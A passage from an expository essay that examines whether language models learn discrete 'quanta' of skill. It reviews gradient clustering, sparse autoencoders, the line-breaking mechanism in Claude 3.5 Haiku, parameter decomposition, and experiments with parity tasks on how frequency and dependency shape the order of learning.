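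Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and report that in most of these, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples. This is better evidence of coherence than a selection of good clusters would be, but it still depends on people recognising a theme in examples they already know come from the same cluster.

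Gordon and colleagues then compared their clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from the larger Pythia-70M, meaning that the feature was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but a match doesn't show that both divide the tokens in the same way. For example, a feature that responds to every asterisk could match both the multiplication cluster and the italics cluster. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features are usually active on a token while their method assigns it to at most one cluster.

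They also tested whether the clusters hold together in larger models by computing the susceptibilities of the same tokens in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The conductance was well below 1 in all of them, so the clusters are not specific to one small model. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, although larger models should have more quanta according to the quanta hypothesis. Gordon and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the lower number, including noisier estimates in larger models and more overlap between patterns, but whichever is right, the number of clusters is evidently not the number of quanta.

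Their own explanation of the clusters doesn't require quanta. It uses what they call modes, statistical patterns in the text that make certain tokens likely in certain contexts. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to all the modes, and a cluster forms when many tokens share a dominant mode to which the model responds strongly. The response can have any strength, so coherent clusters would appear even if the model had learned every pattern gradually.

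### Atoms that change behaviour

None of these experiments shows that a cluster corresponds to something one can change in the model. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) tested this for whole training examples instead of single tokens. The model was Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Fine-tuning adjusted only 2.2 million added parameters, which kept the gradients to a manageable size.

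Rosser compressed each gradient from 2.2 million to 6,800 numbers and corrected for curvature, so that a few highly sensitive directions wouldn't dominate. An algorithm then searched for 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of only a few atoms approximates each example's gradient:

gradient of example i ≈ a_i1 d_1 + a_i2 d_2 + … + a_i500 d_500,

with most of the weights a_ij equal to zero. This is called sparse dictionary learning. Unlike spectral clustering, it allows an example to rely on several atoms.

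Only a minority of the atoms were coherent. Rosser measured an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. This was above 0.5 for five atoms and above 0.1 for 43. Rosser regards most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. The atoms generally grouped examples by type of task rather than topic.

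Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters, or subtracted them, at several strengths, and tested the altered models on 100 questions per atom. The share of answers with bulleted lists rose from 33% to 94% in one direction and fell to 0% in the other. The share of yes/no answers rose only from 39% to 51% in one direction but also fell to 0% in the other. The share of answers with code was 42% in the unaltered model and ranged from 28% to 58% in the altered models.

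The large increase in bulleted lists is good evidence that this atom affects a specific behaviour. The decreases are less convincing because a large enough change to the parameters can damage a model generally. Rosser notes that the model stopped making sense at high strengths in the yes/no test. A comparison with random directions of the same length would have helped, but Rosser doesn't report one. The bulleted-list atom had a coherence of only 0.103, compared with 0.647 for the yes/no atom, so a tight group of gradients does not imply strong control over behaviour.

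These atoms are also much broader than most quanta would have to be. Answering factual questions surely takes many separate pieces of knowledge. An atom may instead capture how fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a type of request, using abilities it already had.

### What would make a cluster convincing

The samples in these studies may be too small to capture the long tail of rare quanta that the quanta hypothesis describes. If quanta frequencies follow the power law implied by α = 0.083, and each token relies on one quantum, only about 107 quanta should occur at least five times in a random sample of 10,000 tokens. About 65% of the tokens would rely on rarer quanta, with too few examples to form a recognisable cluster. Restricting the sample to confident predictions helps, because a small model has presumably not learned the rarest quanta, but it's unclear how much. POLCA's English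 experiment had a stricter limit, since each cluster had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, or 2.4%. Under the same assumptions, only the three most common quanta would reach that frequency.

The researcher also partly determines the number of clusters. QDG can divide the same tokens into 100 or 1,000 clusters as easily as 400, and other methods have settings with similar effects. In Rosser's list of the 50 most coherent atoms, grammar correction appears three times and code generation five times. These repeats might be separate skills or arbitrary pieces of the same skill. Repeating the procedure with other settings, text samples and models trained with other seeds would help show which, because a real subtask should keep roughly the same members. Even a stable cluster might contain several quanta that usually occur together.

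That is a particular danger for methods that assign each token to a single cluster. If most tokens are polygenic, as Michaud and colleagues believe, predicting a comma might rely on one quantum for recognising the end of a clause and another for the style of legal documents, and the algorithm has to ignore one. POLCA and sparse dictionary learning avoid this restriction, but no experiment described here shows that they assign the right combination of skills to ordinary text. The addition task could be a first test, because predicting a tens digit with a carry requires two known skills. A good method should put such a digit in both the cluster for its position and the cluster for carrying.

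A clustering method should at least beat simple baselines, such as sorting tokens by the predicted token or by the last few words of the context. Otherwise, it may only be grouping predictions by output. A more specific test would be to collect commas that people judge to have different functions, and different tokens that have the same function, and check whether the clusters follow the function. Gordon and colleagues give many examples of this kind, but one can't tell from examples how often a method groups tokens incorrectly.

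Labels need a similar check, because people can find a common theme in almost any 25 snippets of text. It would be better to write the label from half of the cluster, then ask people who haven't seen that half to use it to pick out the remaining members from a mixture. The mixture should include tokens from other clusters with the same predicted token, since otherwise a label such as "commas" would pass. Repeating the test with random groups of tokens would show how often people succeed by luck.

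The computation and memory required make all of this harder. Michaud and colleagues needed a few hours on a powerful graphics processor to compare 10,000 gradients from a very small model. At ordinary precision, storing those gradients all at once would take about 760 gigabytes. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, from about 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens to 50 trillion for 10 million. POLCA also requires gradients from many checkpoints, about 70 in the English experiment. Compressing the gradients greatly reduces these requirements, but Rosser acknowledges that it discards information. One can check whether the clusters agree with and without compression on a small model, but this wouldn't guarantee that they agree on a large one.

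Real text has no list of true subtasks to compare the clusters with. Researchers could instead add artificial subtasks to ordinary training text at frequencies they control. For instance, they could invent words that follow simple rules. They could then measure how many of these subtasks a method recovers, how rare a subtask can be before the method misses it, and what happens when one token requires two of them. This would be more realistic than the parity problem, because the artificial subtasks would compete with everything else the model learns.

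Learning curves offer a partial check on whether clusters match natural subtasks. QDG and susceptibilities use only the trained model, so the history of the loss on each token is independent evidence. If a cluster reflects a real subtask, its tokens should improve more closely together than other tokens with the same output and similar frequency. POLCA already selects tokens that change together, so its clusters would need to be tested on a different training run. Clusters would also provide the groups of tokens needed to compare the PolyPythias seeds. But neither test can replace disabling a mechanism inside the network and seeing which predictions get worse.

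## Can quanta be found inside the network?

Researchers have to locate a mechanism before they can disable it, and single neurons are poor places to look because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent properties of the text as directions in the space of activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles. These directions are called features, and current methods can extract millions of them from one model, each of which might indicate a quantum.

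### Sparse autoencoders

Like Rosser's atoms for gradients, the features of a sparse autoencoder add up to an approximation of a model's activations x:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F.

The directions d_i and the constant b are the same for every token. The list of directions is called a dictionary. The strengths f_i depend on x, are never negative, and are nearly all zero on any one token. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by the length of its direction.

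Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some had an obvious effect on predictions. For example, after a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", two features contributed most to predicting "sad" over "happy", as we would expect for a polygenic token. One responds to people wanting time to themselves and the other to expressions of sadness.

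Words that appear more often also seem more likely to have their own features. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 words from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had their own feature. Chemical elements that were mentioned often almost always did, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer words. A word had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever became active. In the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million, so the threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

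This resembles the claim that models learn the most useful quanta first, but all three dictionaries describe the same model, so if the largest has a feature for a rare element and the smallest does not, the difference lies in the dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even among 34 million features. They also note that the autoencoders and the model learned from similar mixtures of text, so they can't tell whose training data sets the threshold. A concept also may not need its own feature, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

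The same comparison also showed feature splitting. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. It's hard to say which of these, if any, would be the quantum.

The penalty can cause such splits even if the network contains no corresponding units. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "bridge" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates both with strength 1. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, the penalty is 2. A single feature along the diagonal reproduces the activations exactly with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors adding a feature for every common combination, if the dictionary has room. But some additional features are not splits. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of features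 about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

Features and quanta are also different kinds of things. A quantum is supposed to be a mechanism that does something, while a feature only indicates that some information is available at a certain layer. Several mechanisms could write the same feature, and many others could read it.

The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent some properties as directions, from a strong claim, that such directions are the basic units of everything a network represents. According to the essay, the weak claim is well supported and the strong one is much more speculative. Using features as quanta requires something close to the strong claim.

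### How a model counts characters

By comparing gradients, Michaud and colleagues found a cluster of newline predictions in text with a limited line length. It is one of the few proposed quanta whose mechanism researchers have since examined in detail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the 19-million-parameter Pythia model in which the behaviour was first found.

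They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens without their character counts. It has to count the characters on the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space and compare that with the length of the next word. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. "Tin" would fit, but "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the right prediction is a newline.

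Ten features from a dictionary track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count goes up. For most counts, two features are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features correspond to points along this curve, and the model can represent the counts in between by mixing neighbouring features.

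A curve stores the count better than a straight line would. On a line, keeping 150 positions far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise would require very large activations for the highest counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all activations stay about the same size. Gurnee and colleagues mention similar curves that other researchers found for colours, dates and years.

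The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. The model stores the width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. A single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the relevant distances.

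Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict newlines in real data, it scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Interventions support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count strongly affected the loss only when the next token was a newline. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count of 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether Haiku predicted a newline in the "aluminum" example.

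### One unit or many?

The character count looks like a single unit when judged by the effect of removing it. It occupies a small subspace, and removing it mostly worsens one recognisable group of predictions.

However, several attention heads together produce the count. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers give a better one (0.97). The model uses a partly different set of heads to measure the line width. Some of the heads that help count in ordinary lines also respond to "@@", a marker in lists of changes to computer code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably.

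The final decision also depends on predicting the next word. In the example, Haiku needs knowledge of chemistry to infer that the sentence describes aluminum before it can determine that the word won't fit. By Michaud and colleagues' definition, this newline is polygenic, although gradient clustering would put it in the same cluster as the other newlines. The cluster may well be a real subtask, but it can't correspond to one indivisible module.

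The ten features are not much better candidates for quanta. Their number and ranges are surprisingly stable, since dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in very similar ways, but some of the features also split. Of three features for roughly the same range of counts, one is active at any line width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active on lines that are nearly full. A single feature also marks only one part of the curve and is of little use without its neighbours.

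Even the count as a whole may be a matter of degree. A model that can locate its position only to within 20 characters can predict that a newline is unlikely near the start of a long line, and a more accurate count would lower its loss further. Within Haiku, the second layer refines the first layer's rough estimate. The skill could also have improved gradually during training as the estimate became more precise, but this is a guess because Gurnee and colleagues studied only the finished model.

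Line breaking may also be an unusually clean case. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked in three open models for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found clean curves where a model can read the quantity off the current token. Where it has to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Character counts don't fit this rule well, because Haiku has to add up the lengths of many tokens and still represents the total as a clean curve. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is so clear because the model does the task so well. If so, the skills that researchers can analyze most easily are a biased sample of what models can do.

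### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's parameters instead of its activations. This is closer to the definition of a quantum, since the parameters are what training changes and what does the computing. The idea is to write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Component c measures how far the incoming activations point along v_c and writes a multiple of u_c into the output. If the activations are at right angles to v_c, the component writes nothing. For example, let v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1). The input (3, 0) uses only the first component, (0, 2) uses only the second, and (3, 2) uses both.

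A matrix has infinitely many such splits, and allowing more components than rows or columns adds more possibilities. The method therefore searches for a split in which the model needs as few components as possible on each token. An auxiliary network assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. If g is 0, shrinking the component by any amount, or removing it, should not change the model's output on that token. If g is 1, the component has to stay as it is. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the output close to the original model's.

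Removing any combination of the unimportant components, not just all of them together, must leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose one component raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that removes everything at once. Removing only one would change the prediction, so both are important under the stricter rule.

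In an early version of the approach, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (Braun and colleagues, 2025), every component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) switched to the small components described above, each belonging to one matrix, and tested them by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant ones. But random tests can easily miss the most damaging combinations, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversarial test, which searches for the removals that change the output most.

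Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition covered 24 matrices and used about 10,000 components, of which 205, or about 2%, were needed for an average token. The components tended to be important on coherent kinds of text. As a proof of concept, they also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

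Like POLCA and sparse dictionary learning, this approach suits polygenic tokens, because predicting a token can involve any number of components. It also allows for mechanisms that span several attention heads, as in the line-breaking case. Most of the attention components that Bushnaq and colleagues found span several heads.

A quantum would have to be a group of components, however, because each component belongs to a single matrix and a mechanism usually needs several matrices. The 205 components that a typical token relies on should therefore not be counted as 205 quanta. For example, one mechanism in the model detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", using a component in the matrix that determines what a token looks for and another in the matrix that determines what earlier tokens offer. The first component also works with a third, which has mostly the same role as the second. Bushnaq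 and colleagues proposed a way to group components but rarely used it, because single components were usually interpretable on their own.

Some components may instead be too large. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a few took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along v_c and the other when they pointed the opposite way. They penalized frequent use to discourage such mergers, but they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

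### How much of the model is in the components?

The decomposed model had a loss of 2.72 on held-out text with all its components switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the components judged important on each token switched on, its loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly Bushnaq and colleagues defined "important". This increase matters more than it looks, because the original model reached the same loss after only 8% to 12% of its training.

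This matters a great deal for the quanta hypothesis, according to which a model learns mostly rare quanta late in training. The gap in loss is as large as the model's improvement over at least the last 88% of training. The decomposition may capture the common skills and miss the rare ones, or it may make every prediction slightly worse, which would be less of a problem. Comparing the losses on individual tokens could distinguish these cases. If the gap is concentrated on tokens that the original model learned late, the components leave out the skills that are supposed to produce the scaling law.

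The adversarial test gives another reason for caution. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the divergence between the outputs of the decomposed and original models was 0.83. After 160 steps it was about 25. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so these removals make the model confidently wrong rather than just uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Still, many components that seem irrelevant to a token can evidently affect the model's output on it when the wrong combination is removed.

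The decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, when both used the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders were less robust to being tested on a different one. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less feature splitting. That would be an important advantage here, because a unit that splits whenever the researcher allows more units is a poor candidate for an indivisible quantum.

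Work on larger models has begun. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained parameter decompositions on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, with an average of 32 components in use. The researchers allowed 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the others, although Qwen-3-8b is much larger than Gemma-2-2b. As with the clusters, the researchers choose the total number of components, so it can't be used to count the model's skills.

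### Following a unit through training

All of these decompositions describe finished models, so they don't show whether the units formed suddenly. Naidu and colleagues used probes to decode a carry from the activations before the loss on addition dropped, so a unit and the improvement it brings may not appear at the same time.

To follow a feature, one has to find it again at earlier checkpoints. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint is risky, because a feature may appear or split merely because the dictionaries differ. A single dictionary trained on activations from all checkpoints avoids this, but it can still make gradual growth look sudden. A typical autoencoder computes the strength of a feature as

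f = max(0, w · x + c),

where w and c are learned constants. If c is −1 and w · x rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 10,000 training steps, the feature is completely inactive for the first 5,000 steps and then starts to grow. An observer who recorded only whether it was active would see it switch on at step 5,000. This is the same problem as with benchmark scores that have a threshold.

The growth of a parameter component can be measured without a threshold. If the unit vectors u and v are the component's directions in the finished model, then uᵀ W_t v measures how strongly the matrix W_t at training step t already carries signals from v to u. Plotting this value against t would give a growth curve for each component. One could compare these curves with the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, in which skills that arrive later take proportionally longer to grow. The measure is imperfect because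 other components with similar directions contribute to it, and a mechanism could change direction while it forms.

Induction heads would be a good first test. They are known to form abruptly, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that earlier work with parameter decomposition had already identified them in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task. If their components turned out to grow gradually, a smooth growth curve for some other skill would be little evidence of how suddenly that skill arrived.

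### What a quantum would have to look like

As with clusters, a group of features or components should count as a quantum only if it covers roughly the same tokens when researchers change the method's settings. The San Francisco feature fails this test, while the ten counting features do fairly well.

A quantum should also appear in networks trained with other random seeds. Researchers can check this by comparing the tokens on which each unit is active, or the tokens each network predicts worse when they remove the unit. They can't compare directions, because the same information can lie along entirely different directions in two networks. If two networks count characters with different numbers of heads, but removing the count worsens predictions of the same newlines, they perform the same subtask with different mechanisms. Researchers would then have to replace the strict definition of a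 quantum as a module with one based on function.

If a larger model seems to lack a unit that a smaller one in the same family has, the method may have missed it, as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed many London boroughs, so it is better to test the behaviour first and then look for the mechanism. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the line-breaking study with open models, including Pythia-410m and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts newlines. This doesn't contradict the quanta hypothesis, because the models come from different families. A model trained on more text with fixed line lengths should learn to count characters earlier than a larger model trained on little of it.

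The hardest requirement is that, before removing a unit, researchers should name the tokens whose loss will rise and say by how much. Under the quanta hypothesis, if the loss on a group of newlines fell from 3 nats to 0.5 when the model learned to count, removing the counting unit should bring it back to about 3. In practice the loss might rise further, because other parts of the network have come to depend on that unit and would receive meaningless input. Replacing the unit's activity with its average, instead of zero, would reduce this problem.

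The line-breaking mechanism already meets part of this requirement, since removing the character count mainly harms the prediction of newlines. But outsiders can't trace how the mechanism developed during training, because the checkpoints of Claude 3.5 Haiku aren't public. The PolyPythias include public checkpoints of Pythia-410m for ten seeds. If that model breaks lines well enough, one could remove the count from all ten networks and check whether the loss returns to its level before the drop.

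## Are subtasks learned in order of frequency?

Researchers can measure when a model learns a skill without knowing the mechanism behind it. In the original quanta theory, this time depends only on how often the skill is used, because the theory assumes that quanta are independent and equally hard to learn. But a model could also learn a skill late because the skill is hard, because it builds on something the model hasn't learned yet, or because learning more common skills delays it.

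### The domino effect

When Liu and colleagues trained a network on a common and a rare parity task, the rare one made rapid progress only once the network had finished the common one. They call this the domino effect, and they explain it as competition between skills for the network's updates. In their resource model, u_i is the part of skill i that the network still lacks, which falls from 1 towards 0:

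du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0).

A skill's share of each update depends on the strength of its gradient, p_i u_i, relative to the other skills' gradients. The constant η sets the speed of learning, and N_0 represents the part of each update that is wasted, for instance on noise. Suppose two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and nothing is wasted. The common skill gets 90% of the first update. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned 40% of the rare one, which now gets 87% of the next update.

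Without waste, the shares add up to 1, so the total amount of skill grows at a constant rate, and doubling the training steps doubles the number of skills learned. In the original theory, doubling the steps multiplies the number of skills by only 2^(1/(α+1)), which is 1.64 if α is 0.4. Liu and colleagues also describe a stricter domino model, in which each skill is so much more common than the next that the network learns them strictly one at a time. Skills that follow a power law don't meet this condition far down the list, since with α = 0.4 the 100th skill is only 1.4% more common than the 101st. But the total still grows in proportion to training steps when the network learns several skills at once, because the shares still add up to 1.

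If the number of skills is proportional to the number of steps, the scaling exponent α_S equals α instead of α/(α+1). For the original parity experiment, where α was 0.4, this gives 0.4, which is closer to the measured 0.45 than the original theory's 0.29. The domino model is also closer on learning times. At the measured rate, the 100th subtask should take about 185 times as long to learn as the first, while the domino model predicts 100 times and the original theory about 630. However, when Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with several settings of the Adam optimiser, the exponents under the best settings tended to fall between the two predictions.

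The resource model may explain such intermediate results. As the network learns, the gradients of the remaining skills shrink until N_0 makes up most of the denominator, which is then nearly constant. Each skill then improves at a rate proportional to its own frequency, as under the original rule. Liu and colleagues found that N_0 increases with noisier gradients and smaller batches and decreases with a lower learning rate, so how long the domino effect lasts should depend on the training settings.

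The two theories are hard to distinguish by the average loss on text. With the α of 0.083 from the Pythia models, the thousandth quantum should take 1,000 times as long as the first in the domino model and about 1,770 times as long in the original theory. The predicted exponent for training steps is 0.083 in the domino model and 0.077 in the original theory, and the measured exponents were lower than both.

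Competition between skills affects when a network learns them, but usually not in what order. However, a network with too little capacity for all the skills may not learn them in order of frequency. Liu and colleagues simulated 40 skills in a model with ten parameters and compared several optimisers. With the Lion optimiser, the model learned most skills either completely or not at all, and it sometimes learned a rarer skill but not a more common one.

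### Skills that build on other skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* extended multitask sparse parity to skills that build on one another. Minniti and colleagues cite it for the finding that broad training can provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, text that doesn't use a skill can still help a model learn it. In the original theory, such text only makes the skill rarer.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple dependency directly. They gave a small network strings of 32 bits and asked for three answers on each:

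- the parity of bits 1 and 2
- the parity of bits 3 and 4
- the parity of bits 1 to 4

The answer to the third task is the parity of the answers to the other two, so a network that can already compute those needs only one more step. All three tasks were equally frequent, but the network began to learn the third only after it had mastered the other two.

This order alone doesn't show a dependency, because parity gets much harder as the number of bits grows. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but can't build on the other two tasks. The network took much longer to learn it than the original task. So learning the two simpler tasks did speed up the third, but the network may not have combined their answers. It may instead have benefited from having already learned to use bits 1 to 4.

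### Demand and conditional complexity

Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and dependency in one formula. The time to acquire a quantum q is

T_q ∝ κ_q / p_q.

Here p_q is the quantum's demand, the share of examples that require it, and κ_q is its conditional complexity, which measures how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. To derive this, they consider the direction in parameter space that builds the quantum. Each training step moves the network along that direction by about η p_q s_q, where s_q is the average push from an example that needs the quantum. The network must move a distance d_q before the quantum works reliably, which takes d_q/(η p_q s_q) steps. They define κ_q as d_q/s_q, so a quantum is complex if the network has to move far to build it or if the gradient in that direction is weak.

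Both quantities can change when the network learns something else. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing x^8, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square numbers, because squaring x three times gives x^8.

Suppose skill A has a demand of 1% and a complexity of 10, so it takes 1,000 steps to learn. Skill B has a demand of 5%. Its complexity is 200 if the network learns it from scratch, but only 20 once the network has learned A. Learning B from scratch would take 4,000 steps. Ignoring any earlier progress on B, the network learns A after 1,000 steps and B after another 400, so it learns the rarer skill first. If B's demand were 25%, the network could learn B from scratch in 800 steps, before it learns A.

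κ has no independent definition, so if a common skill is learned late, one can always conclude that it was complex. The formula makes predictions only when researchers can estimate complexity without using the learning time, or can hold it constant.

Minniti and colleagues kept difficulty roughly constant in their experiment with independent parity subtasks by using two bits for every subtask. In one run, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. Two repeats with new seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two in which they reassigned the frequencies to different subtasks gave −0.71 and −0.63. They attribute the departures from frequency order to differences in how easily the network can optimise each subtask and to subtasks that share input bits.

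Another experiment shows how much complexity can outweigh frequency. Each of its 32 tasks was to compute the NAND of a private input bit, which only that task used, and the parity of three other bits, which eight tasks shared. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The shared parity was needed more often than any of the eight tasks' private bits, since every example that needed one of those bits also needed the parity. Yet on the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the private bit by step 750 and the parity only by step 12,550.

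That task also shows what the loss curve for a polygenic prediction should look like. The lowest possible loss for a network that has learned neither part is 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. If the network has learned one part, that part determines the answer half of the time. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits. The measured loss stayed near 0.5 bits between the two steps and then fell to zero. This is one task from one run, but Minniti and colleagues calculated the height of the plateau from the task instead of fitting it to the curve.

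### Parents and children

In hierarchical sparse parity, Minniti and colleagues arranged the subtasks in trees. The correct answer for a parent at the top of a tree is the parity of two bits. The correct answer for a child is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of two bits of its own. The network receives only the input bits, a label for the subtask and the correct answer, so it has to learn any connection between parent and child from these.

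They trained networks on 16 parents and 32 children and varied the ratio of training examples for each child to those for its parent. With three seeds, this gave 96 parent–child pairs for each ratio.

| Questions about the child for each question about its parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The middle row is hard to reconcile with an order based only on how often each question occurs. The networks learned 89 of 96 parents no later than their children, although questions about the children occurred twice as often in the data. The last row shows that a network doesn't have to learn a simpler parent before its child. When the child is common enough, the network seems to learn it directly, as with skill B in the example above.

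Minniti and colleagues checked this interpretation by reconstructing the loss curve in two ways. One treated every subtask as a separate skill, and the other counted a child subtask as learned only if the network had also learned its parent. The two reconstructions coincided at a ratio of 1.1, but at a ratio of 5 the median error was 0.070 bits with separate skills and 0.136 bits with dependencies. A subtask's prerequisites can therefore depend on the dataset as well as on the subtask itself.

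However, learning the parent first doesn't prove that the network uses it to learn the child. A child's answer depends on more bits and is harder to learn even from scratch. This experiment had no equivalent of Liu and colleagues' independent task, such as a child of equal difficulty whose parent is missing from the data.

In a deeper hierarchy with 60 subtasks, frequency alone predicted learning times well. Learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98 (R² = 0.914), very close to the original theory's 1/p. At the same frequency, each additional level of depth made a subtask take about 1.14 times as long to learn, so a subtask four levels further down would take about 1.7 times as long. Adding depth to the fit raised R² only to 0.932. Minniti and colleagues conclude that depth slows learning modestly here, but not that parents are strictly necessary or that the network reuses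 their answers.

### A network that names numbers

The researchers chose the skills in these experiments. Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover quanta from a small transformer that writes numbers as English words, turning 42017 into "forty two thousand seventeen". The transformer had three layers and about 29,000 parameters, and they trained it for 5,000 steps on 300 numbers of up to six digits.

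They estimated how much the overall update in each stretch of training between two checkpoints helped the network predict each word. The estimate is the learning rate times the dot product of the prediction's gradient and the gradient for the whole training set. This gives a table with one row per prediction and one column per stretch of training.

They then approximated the table for each layer as a sum of candidate quanta. Each candidate has a list of the predictions that use it and a curve showing when it developed. A prediction either uses a candidate or does not, and all predictions that use it follow the same curve. An algorithm added candidates one at a time until the next one would explain less than 3% of the squared error in its layer. This produced 13 candidates. Three developed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others appeared in separate bursts between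 about steps 250 and 1,500.

The candidates explained 45% to 53% of the squared variation on held-out predictions, depending on the layer. The same number of components explained 75% to 79% when they didn't have to use yes-or-no lists and their curves could be negative. About a fifth of the table, by absolute size, consisted of updates that made a prediction worse, and the candidates can't represent those updates. So describing even this very regular task with discrete, purely helpful units loses a lot of what happened during training.

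To test whether the candidates describe the finished network, Minniti and colleagues built a second model from them, called a Q-model. They trained it to imitate the transformer's internal updates at 200 checkpoints. It has 36% as many parameters as the transformer. The table compares the two models on 300 held-out numbers.

| | Transformer | Q-model |
|---|---|---|
| Single words right, given the correct words before | 93.1% | 86.3% |
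| Whole numbers right | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The two models predicted the same word 84.7% of the time. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 80% of the time just by both being right. The Q-model therefore reproduces much of the transformer's ability, but the agreement is weak evidence that it works in the same way.

Some of its units are easy to interpret. Each candidate writes to the output through three smaller units called writers. Minniti and colleagues tried to describe when each writer and each candidate is active, using one or two properties such as "after the word hundred". The descriptions of 23 of the 39 writers had an F1 score above 0.7 on new examples (1 is perfect), but those of only 6 of the 13 candidates reached 0.7. One candidate's best description, "end of the number or six-digit input", scored 0.58 and doesn't sound like one skill.

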